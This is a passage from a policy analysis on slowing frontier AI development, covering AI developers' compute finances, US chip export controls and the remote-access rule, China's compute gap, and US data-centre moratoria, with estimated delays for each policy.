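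The compute figure for the third quarter comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. About half of that spending went on compute that Anthropic rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the quarter's accounts are unaudited and that the loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

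Revenue from OpenAI's customers probably does not yet cover the roughly $50 billion the company has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Its annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*. It reached $50 billion only in September, so revenue for the whole year is likely to be below $50 billion. In March, OpenAI was reportedly planning to spend about $600 billion in total by 2030. The Decoder describes older projections in which the company loses $47 billion in 2028 and breaks even only in 2030, on revenue of $200 billion.

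The larger gap is between today's revenue and the compute developers have ordered for later years. Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Nearly half is due by 2030, according to ChannelNews' *Anthropic : 33 milliards de dollars de revenus et 104 milliards de pertes*. Spread evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2030, that portion comes to about $105 billion a year. Tom's Hardware reached almost the same figure, $103 billion a year, by averaging Anthropic's five largest contracts over their terms.

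If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its October rate of $81 billion a year, it could pay for about three quarters of this compute, and only if it spent nothing on anything else. Paying for the remaining quarter and all other costs depends on further growth or more money from investors. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* argues that revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year for Anthropic to recoup what it has committed. This is a large bet, though less extreme than in the second quarter, when revenue was running at $46 billion a year, less than half of the same yearly payments.

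### What investors add

Anthropic could survive a bad year or two. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November it went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The offering and a private sale of shares totaled $107.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to the co-founders for some of their own shares. The rest brought Anthropic's available funds to roughly $250 billion, enough to cover more than two years of payments due under its compute contracts even if every customer left.

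A fall in revenue would therefore not force Anthropic to buy fewer chips for some time. But its managers and investors would probably act well before the cash ran out. They are paying for compute years ahead because they expect demand to grow, so a policy that lowered that expectation could reduce new orders while the company still had money to spend.

Investors can change their minds quickly. Shortly before Anthropic's IPO, some cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed financial details at an investor event. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes this as part of a wider sell-off, in which investors doubted that spending on data centres would pay off soon enough and worried about rising borrowing costs. Even so, investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered, according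 to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

The companies that supply the compute also depend on this confidence. Chipmakers and cloud companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for their plans. Meta has been seeking to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX has signed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers. Anthropic warned in its filing that if its suppliers lost access to finance, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

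Some suppliers are also investors. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, rent compute to it, resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private sale. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, these companies would lose sales and their investments would lose value just when Anthropic might need more money from them. Higher borrowing costs could therefore slow the growth of compute even if no customer left. But a government would have little control over the size of the effect, since a small increase might do nothing and a large one might set off a crash.

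### The two opposite effects of lower demand

Suppose a government bars some firms from using AI for certain kinds of work, and a developer loses customers as a result. The developer can immediately use the chips that served those customers for research, which can speed up its research at first. But it also loses the customers' fees, so it can afford fewer chips later, and its research can then slow down.

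A made-up case shows how long each phase might last. Its starting point comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a theoretical paper about agreements to pause frontier AI. Gan assumes that a developer working at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research and 5% into safety research, leaving 45% for customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, not from data.

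Now the developer loses a fifth of its customer load, or 9% of its compute, and moves those chips to capability research. Research rises from 50% to 59% of compute, an increase of 18%. Because of the lost revenue, total compute then grows only threefold a year. After t years, research compute as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been is

(59/50) × (3/4)^t

This falls to 1 after about seven months. After one year, the developer has 11.5% less research compute than it would have had, which the delay rule converts to a delay of one month. After two years, it has about a third less, which converts to three and a half months.

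The early gain lasts longer if past research counts as well as current research, as it does when researchers build on earlier results. For nearly a year after the customers leave, the developer's total research compute since their departure stays above its old path. But the gain is small, because quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress in Gan's model. At that rate, 18% more compute makes research about 9% faster.

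The seven months depend heavily on the numbers that go in. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change to the example | Research compute is back on its old path after |
|---|---|
| No change | 7 months |
| Compute grows 3.5-fold a year | 15 months |
| Compute grows twofold a year | 3 months |
| Research starts at 66% and customers at 27%, as at Anthropic | 3 months |
| Growth slows only after a year | 19 months |

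The delay before growth slows could easily be a year or more, because Anthropic buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the total value of seven large contracts at $630 billion, and Anthropic must pay 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. It has some room to cut back sooner. It can stop renting compute at short notice, and from early 2027 it can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice.

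The case also assumes that every chip customers stop using goes to research. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its compute, so other customers might take the freed capacity. While demand remains that high, a modest limit on use might not change research or revenue much. If Anthropic cancelled short-term compute instead, it would save money but gain no chips for research.

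When a developer loses revenue, the loss can be far larger than the value of the compute it frees. If demand for Anthropic's services had been a fifth lower in the first half of 2026, the company would have lost about $3.3 billion in revenue and freed about $0.5 billion of compute. That is nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute, although Anthropic would also have paid less commission to the companies that resell Claude. In 2025, customers paid for a much smaller part of the compute bill, so a fall in demand would have reduced the budget for chips much less.

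The most important assumption is that compute keeps growing more slowly year after year. A one-time loss of a fifth of customers does not imply this. Suppose revenue fell by a fifth and then grew as fast as before, and total compute followed revenue. The developer would have a fifth less compute than planned but would use 59% of it for research instead of 50%. Its research compute would settle about 6% below the planned path, a delay of only two weeks.

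A longer delay would require the government to keep tightening its rules, or investors to conclude that AI will earn less for years to come. A rule expected to last only a few months would probably bring about neither, and could leave the developer slightly further ahead than if there had been no rule.

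## Controls on who may buy or rent advanced chips

A government can control compute directly by deciding who may buy advanced chips or rent time on them. The United States has done this since October 2022, but only for foreign customers, mainly Chinese ones. Its export controls provide four years of evidence on how well a state can keep compute from a developer, but much less on what would happen if a state restricted its own companies.

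### Why governments can control chips

Developers need compute, methods and data. Methods and data are information, so they are easy to copy and hard to withdraw once shared. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter export controls, argued that compute is the only one of the three whose supply a government can influence for long.

Four properties of chips make these controls possible. First, large concentrations of chips are detectable, because a data centre with tens of thousands of them needs a lot of power and cooling. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to look for such sites with satellite images, infrared sensors and supply-chain records. Second, chips are excludable, since two companies cannot use the full power of the same chip at once, whereas any number of companies can use a published method. Third, chips are quantifiable,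 so a regulator can set a numerical limit. American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Fourth, very few firms can make the chips.

Controls are harder to enforce on smaller quantities of chips, because a few hundred are much easier to hide than a few hundred thousand. Companies can also rent chips over the internet without possessing them, so a rule about where chips go may not determine who uses them.

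### What each supplier country could do alone

American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority to restrict advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, even if the chips never enter the country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this rule still applies worldwide.

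The other main suppliers each hold one stage of production:

| Country | What its companies supply | Likely effect if its government stopped exports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs and some chipmaking tools | Foreign buyers lose most leading AI chips, and American buyers can get more |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | Almost no new leading AI chips reach anyone within months |
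| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Chip production falls sharply once stocks of memory run out |
| Netherlands | The most advanced lithography machines | Existing factories keep working but can add little advanced capacity |

Taiwan could slow frontier AI the most in the short term. If it stopped exports for a year, the world's stock of AI chips would hardly grow, and the delay rule implies a delay of up to 12 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the leading developers could outbid other users for existing chips. South Korea has a little less leverage, since the American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory. A Dutch ban would take the longest to have an effect, because factories already own the machines that make today's chips.

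So far, these chokepoints have mostly extended American policy. Since 2022 the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to keep chipmaking equipment from China, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, says both countries took part unwillingly. Some members of Congress want to force them to match American limits. IFP considers deep-ultraviolet immersion tools, which came before the most advanced lithography machines, especially important. Some Chinese factories can still buy these tools, and even China's current output of AI chips depends on imported equipment.

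### From the first controls to the sale of H200s

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips, as BIS explained when it revised them. A year later, BIS tightened the performance limits and banned shipments of chips to third countries if the chips were meant for companies headquartered in China. In December 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

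The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had already banned exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the earlier limits. But in December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the far more powerful H200.

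The resulting sales could have been large. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new policy could permit exports of up to a million chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. An H200 has about the same peak performance as an H100, so the approved chips equal roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

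### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for advanced chips rose after the October 2023 rule in countries near China, where companies built data centres to sell computing time to Chinese customers. On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule meant to close this route.

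The rule's central provision requires an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a company from China, or from another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS counts linked data centres together. Exporters must check who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers chips already abroad if a data centre later starts using them for such customers.

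The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments each month. The data-centre provision exempts computing time for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

According to the Commerce Department's text, the rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that it took effect immediately. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

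The threshold is low enough to stop a Chinese developer from renting a frontier training cluster in one place. OpenAI's data centres have more than 2,000 times the threshold's computing power. But Barnett's results suggest that 750 chips would be enough for a good deal of research on methods.

BIS will decide on licences case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many it grants. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, which the House passed but which has not become law. BIS now says its October 2023 rule already prohibited such services. Morrison Foerster considers this contestable, and a data-centre company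 facing penalties for past rentals would have good reason to challenge it.

Enforcement also depends on relations with China. Commerce was slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and President Trump suggested that the delay may have been meant to avoid upsetting Beijing. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist on 23 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than Commerce, wrote the new rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Controls are hard to count on for any fixed number of months if officials tighten or relax them to suit trade talks.

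### How much compute the controls keep from China

China's own factories replace only a small part of what the controls keep out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, using assumptions generous to Huawei, projects that the company's output will rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. It projects that the total computing power of those chips will still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's output will grow faster. IFP figures cited by the Hudson Institute put Huawei at 1 to 2% of all American production in 2026.

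Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, which a finished AI chip needs in addition to processor dies, as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. Processor manufacturing capacity does not seem to limit Huawei at present. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make millions of Huawei's processor dies using less than half its advanced capacity. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. As Chinese memory production grows, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips becomes the main limit. Epoch AI expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

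Smuggling has made up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimated its scale in two ways. First, it added up allegations from 2024 and 2025 of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total for false or exaggerated reports and for undetected cases. Second, it estimated the size of the resale market from press investigations of vendors and transactions, drawing partly on earlier work by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The two estimates overlap substantially, which is somewhat reassuring, although both depend on what journalists and investigators happened to uncover.

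Renting could soon rival smuggling as a source of compute for China. IFP estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says that rented chips could increase China's compute by at least 60% in 2026. If that increase is on top of all China's other compute, a 60% rise would make rented chips about 38% of the total, a higher share than IFP estimates for 2026.

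The delay rule can convert these shares into months. Suppose the November rule cut off all rented compute, Chinese developers found no replacement, and China's compute normally grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips:

| Rented share of China's compute | Delay to Chinese developers |
|---|---|
| 25% (IFP, end of 2026) | 3 months |
| 33% (IFP, end of 2027) | 4 months |
| 38% (IAPS, 2026) | 5 months |

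The actual delay will be shorter if BIS grants many licences, if smuggling increases, or if methods keep improving without more compute. It could be longer for a developer that does its largest training runs on chips rented abroad that are newer than those it can get at home. According to IFP, the White House alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 this way, on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Singh reports that a former OpenAI researcher has alleged that four Chinese developers, including Moonshot, built their latest models with Nvidia chips barred from export to China.

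### The gap between Chinese and American models

IFP estimates that America has about ten times as much usable AI compute as China, and that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. It gives the same estimate for how far open-weight models trail the frontier. The two gaps are hard to separate because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

There is little sign that the gap between Chinese and American models, measured in months, is closing or widening. IFP expects Chinese organisations to match the capability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which dates from spring 2026, by the end of the year. That would again put them about eight months behind. Kimi K3 looked like a major step towards the American frontier when it came out in July, but in late November it still trailed the best American models in Arena's user votes.

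An eight-month lag now means a larger difference in capability, though, because time horizons double faster than they used to. The time horizon of a developer eight months behind used to be a little under half the leader's and is now about a fifth. Comparisons of released models may also understate the gap if American companies keep more powerful models for internal use than Chinese companies do.

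Even so, eight months is a surprisingly short lag for a tenfold difference in compute. A stock of chips growing 3.3-fold a year takes about 23 months to grow tenfold, so if capability depended on compute alone, Chinese models would be nearly two years behind. National totals are a rough guide to what any one developer can use, but spillover probably explains much of the gap between 23 months and eight. IFP cites an American industry estimate that preventing distillation could add about seven months to the lead.

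It is also unclear how much of the gap the controls caused. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, the China researcher Kyle Chan listed a shortage of capital alongside the shortage of compute. He said that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry care more about efficient models, adoption and robotics than about being first to the most general AI. Without the controls, Chinese developers would have had more chips but might still have been behind.

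### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Supporters argue that the controls have worked where the United States has enforced them, and that its lead over China in AI capability is small because enforcement has been loose. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI compute. The advantage in access to compute is much smaller, which IFP attributes to approved sales, smuggling, cloud services and foreign factories that may have made chips for Chinese companies' intermediaries. IFP thinks much tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the advantage in access to well over 100-fold and add several months to the lead. With the other measures it proposes, including those against distillation, the lead might grow to more than two years in the best case.

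CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* adds that a shortage of chips will hurt more as frontier models get larger. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and some experts expect the largest runs in 2030 to need millions. The paper's claim is plausible for the very largest models, but followers may not need as many chips to copy a capability that already exists.

Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own supply chain. There is good evidence that China intends to do so, but the controls have so far increased its motivation to make chips more than its ability to make them. DeepSeek plans to train its next main model mostly on Huawei chips, in a project due in 2027. Even the offer of H200s did little to restore trust. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in which many Chinese commentators concluded that imported chips were useful but that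 China could not depend on them, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. After four years of controls, though, Huawei still makes only a few per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

That could change after 2030, and this kind of policy could not slow a China that no longer needed foreign chips or tools. But the controls would still help an American government that wanted to slow China's developers over the next two or three years.

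The Cairo Review also points to DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 as evidence that Chinese companies can develop advanced AI despite the restrictions. A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to use them efficiently. But many Chinese developers publish their models and describe their methods, as DeepSeek did with V3, so American companies can apply those methods on far more hardware. If scarcity in China leads to better published methods, the controls may slightly speed up progress at the frontier.

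Another objection is the cost of the controls. The Cairo Review puts the cost of the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and predicts that it will reduce companies' research budgets. This objection is less convincing for chip designers as long as other customers will buy everything they can produce. Makers of chipmaking equipment may find it harder to replace Chinese buyers.

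The Cairo Review also argues that the controls prevent China and the United States from agreeing on AI safety. If so, they could rule out a joint slowdown, which might achieve far more than one country could alone. IFP instead expects a larger lead to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. The two governments have since begun a dialogue on AI with the controls in place, but they have not agreed to slow development.

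A separate argument against control applies to rented chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that open cloud access lets the American government see what Chinese technology companies are doing, keeps customers for American suppliers, and preserves leverage for later. A government can cut off rented chips at short notice but has no practical way to take back chips already sold. When the United States used this leverage in November 2026, it gained a few months' delay at most and gave Chinese developers another reason to switch to Huawei.

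### More chips for companies at home

The controls do not slow progress at the frontier, whatever their effect on China, because the leading developers are American. They may even speed it up. IFP argues that while chips are in short supply, every chip sold to China is one that American organisations cannot use.

If the United States has 72% of Stanford HAI's world total, it has about 12 million H100-equivalents. The nearly 880,000 chips approved for China would increase that by about 7%. If American developers got all of them and used them in the same proportions as their other chips, the delay rule implies that the frontier would move forward by about three weeks. If Nvidia had spare capacity, it could supply both countries and the effect would be close to zero. The exemptions in the November rule also suggest a small effect, since American companies can keep shipping chips to their own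 data centres in Malaysia or Brazil.

The controls could still help a government that wanted to slow frontier AI progress by other means. IFP argues that a larger lead over China would let American companies move compute from automated AI research to safety work or to customers. The export rules do not require this, and a larger lead does little to make it easier for a company that competes mainly with other American companies.

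To slow the frontier by controlling chip sales, the United States would have to limit what American companies may buy. Such limits would be practical to enforce because there are few chip designers and few very large customers. Limits that halved the growth rate of research compute for a year would delay the frontier by about two to six months. But export law does not cover sales within the country, so Congress would probably need to pass a new law.

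## Limits on building data centres

Stopping data centres, unlike rationing chips domestically, often requires no new law, because builders already need permission from several authorities to open one. In 2026, governors, town councils and voters across the United States used these powers, and some members of Congress proposed halting construction nationwide.

### From an empty field to a working data centre

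A builder first needs land and local approval. Towns and counties decide on zoning and site plans, and local utilities supply water and sewerage. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) describes pauses on each of these and, less often, on electricity. The builder then needs state environmental permits. In Texas, every site needs a stormwater permit before crews clear the land, and a site with its own gas turbines also needs an air permit. A site that draws on the grid needs the grid operator to approve its connection. The builder then constructs the data centre and installs the chips last.

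| Step | Usual time | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Land, zoning, water | Varies by town | Towns, counties, local utilities, voters |
| State environmental permits | About two months, longer for air permits | Governors and state regulators |
| Grid connection | Depends on the queue | Grid operators and state utility regulators |
| Construction | A year or more | Congress; states and towns only rarely |
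| Chips | Ordered 12 to 18 months ahead | Congress |

The times overlap, since companies order chips while the buildings are still under construction. The permit times come from *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the energy research firm Rystad Energy. The construction time is an inference from a SemiAnalysis audit described in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). SemiAnalysis expected American data centres able to draw 38 gigawatts (GW) of electricity to open in 2027. By autumn 2026, buildings for 22 GW were under construction, and most of the other 16 GW had been financed, with work under way on the sites.

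State and local governments have the most control before a site is approved. After that, state law often protects the owner's right to build, as National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains. Refusing permits today therefore mostly affects data centres that would open at least a year later.

### Pauses in Texas, New York and hundreds of towns

Texas has more planned capacity than any other state. Before the pauses, Bloom Energy, which sells on-site generators to data centres, projected that Texas would have more than 40 GW by 2028, nearly 30% of the American total, according to EnergyCapital HTX's *New report predicts major data center boom in Texas by 2028*. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a lower estimate from GLJ Research, that Texas will have roughly a quarter of the capacity due to open by 2030.

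Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, stopped new projects in Texas in two steps. On 3 August 2026, he first told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to connect no more data centres until they had audited every applicant. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that large users had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres. The order did not cover sites with their own power or places outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*).

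On 21 September Abbott closed the first of these gaps by telling the state's environmental regulator not to issue permits for data centres. Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that advocacy groups found an automated filing system was still approving construction permits, and the regulator then suspended 17 of them. The regulator had resumed normal reviews by 16 November, less than two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for re-election. One of its first approvals was for a 750-megawatt (MW) gas plant at SpaceX's proposed data centre in the Rio Grande Valley.

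The pause on permits, which had lasted eight weeks, did little to slow construction, but the threat of refusal got companies to answer questions. Before August, only 28 of 377 data-centre companies had replied to the utility regulator's survey on power and water. By 5 November, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had answers for 433 of the 465 projects it asked about. ERCOT's hold on new grid connections was to last until it published the audit, due on 10 December, and regulators met a week later.

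A new pause may follow, because the governor-elect, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She takes office on 19 January 2027 and can then replace Abbott's orders herself and choose who chairs the regulators. But her plans to end tax breaks and give communities a say over sites will probably need Republican votes, because Republicans still control the state Senate, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). Mesa counts 23 senators behind a repeal of the sales-tax exemption, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee. The session ends on 31 May and new laws would generally take effect on 1 September, so the moratorium could last more than seven months.

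New York's pause is longer but affects fewer projects. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul suspended state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres for up to a year. The suspension was narrower than a bill the legislature had passed, which covered every site above 20 MW and added rules on electricity rates and efficiency (Mondaq, *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*). Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, puts the state's operating capacity at 205 MW, compared with 17,378 MW in Virginia. Oregon's governor has since asked for a similar pause (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*).

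Local restrictions are far more numerous. SemiAnalysis counts more than 300 local moratoria, and on 3 November voters in ten states decided another 41 measures and chose the restrictive side in 40. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. The most common type caps a site's power, usually at 25 MW, and others pause approvals for a set period, such as 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) describes a stricter Kansas measure, a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

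### The federal moratorium bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban anyone from starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data centre from the day it became law. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 4214 in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same text in the House as H.R. 9442 in June.

Under the bill, a site of any size counts as an AI data centre if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site that draws more than 20 MW also counts if it has either liquid-cooled hardware or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each. This second test would cover a large site built for AI chips even if its owner denied using it for AI.

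The bill also doesn't define "upgrading", but it treats server racks as part of the data centre, so installing newer racks in an existing building would probably be illegal too. The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the economic gains with workers, and set conditions for future data centres on power bills, the environment, subsidies and union labour. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

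A separate section of the bill would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, probably every country at present. The Energy Department could inspect sites and demand documents, but the bill sets no fines for building data centres.

### What Congress could pass

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will also hold 30 governorships. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

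A federal moratorium is still unlikely. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists only 15 sponsors for the House bill, all Democrats. President Trump could also veto a moratorium. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports him saying that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor". Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

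Bills about who pays for data centres' electricity have better prospects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would change federal permitting and direct the federal energy regulator to protect households from costs that data centres cause. It still faces amendments and a final vote, but 73 votes would be enough to override a veto in the Senate. Other bills would require data centres to disclose their energy and water use, or to pay the full cost of their power.

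Utilities are already charging more for grid connections. For contracts signed from January, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per MW, or $1.5 billion for a 1 GW site. Rystad Energy thinks rules like these could have a greater lasting effect than temporary pauses. However, the rules mostly deter speculative projects, which Rystad had already largely left out of its forecast. A hyperscaler that spends more than $100 billion a year can afford the collateral, so the effect on frontier developers is probably small.

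### What the pauses have delayed so far

Most data centre projects that are delayed go ahead later. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, together worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. That is more than a fifth of the $600 billion that the five hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026, but the comparison exaggerates the loss because the total includes delayed projects and a project's value covers several years of spending. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that one tracker, Sightline, had found only nine cancellations.

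SemiAnalysis checked the restrictions project by project and found a much smaller effect. Local moratoria and New York's pause covered areas with about 21 GW of planned capacity but seemed likely to delay only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW. Other projects already had their approvals, were outside the restricted area, or would not need a permit until the pause had expired. Michigan had 45 moratoria but almost no planned capacity exposed to them.

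The SemiAnalysis audit leaves out the Texas pause on permits, which Rystad covers in its own forecast:

| What Texas does next | Capacity delayed |
|---|---|
| No new pause | About 1 GW nationwide |
| Pause from 19 January to September 2027 | About 3 GW |
| The same pause, with agencies slow to restart | About 7 GW |
| Pauses extended by another year | More than 10 GW |

In the last case, the United States would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177, or about 4% less. If compute fell by the same share, the delay rule would give about 12 days, at the usual growth of 3.3-fold a year. The newest sites will have the best chips, so the delay could be somewhat longer. The 2.3 GW in the SemiAnalysis audit would also cause a delay of less than two weeks, even if all of it opened a year late.

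Ordinary construction problems cause more delay than this. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, and Rystad expects slow building to delay nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 beyond the planned year.

Even in Texas, so many projects are under way that a pause on permits would not matter soon. The state's data centres drew up to 8 GW in 2025, according to The Texas Tribune. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites figures from the research firm Modo Energy for another 25 GW under construction and 4.6 GW with permits. The total is nearly 38 GW, close to Bloom's figure of 40 GW for 2028. The property firm JLL counts only 26 GW built or under construction, which would leave a larger gap to Bloom's figure. Modo's Brandt Vermillion thinks shortages of things like chips are the greater worry if the pause affects only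 projects without permits. If chips run short first, a delay in finishing a building may not reduce the developer's compute.

### What a 12-month national freeze would do

The effect of a national freeze depends mostly on whether it stops permits or construction. Rystad forecasts 121 GW of capacity for 2027 to 2030 and estimates that 16% of it, or about 19 GW, still needs approval. If every state stopped issuing permits for a year, the country would be about 10 GW short at the end of 2029, assuming those sites would otherwise have opened evenly over 2029 and 2030. Under the delay rule, that shortfall means a delay of two or three weeks. Even if all 19 GW were missing at once, the delay would be about five weeks.

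A 12-month ban on all construction and new racks would take effect much sooner. Existing sites would keep running, so developers could continue their research at its current scale and would lose only the growth. The delay rule gives 12 months if companies find no new compute, and less if they find some:

| During the 12 months | Compute grows | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| American companies get no new compute anywhere | Not at all | 12 months |
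| They replace old chips in existing buildings | 1.3-fold | 9 months |
| Other countries add compute as usual | 1.5-fold | 8 months |
| Half of the chips meant for the United States also go abroad | 2.4-fold | 3 months |

The first row is closest to S. 4214, which bans upgrades and most chip exports. The second allows upgrades and uses the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar as a rough guess at what they would add. The last two rows are based on the 22% of new compute that went to other countries in the first half of 2026, and on the assumption that American developers could rent their usual share of it. If methods would improve at the same rate without more compute, each delay could be up to two thirds shorter.

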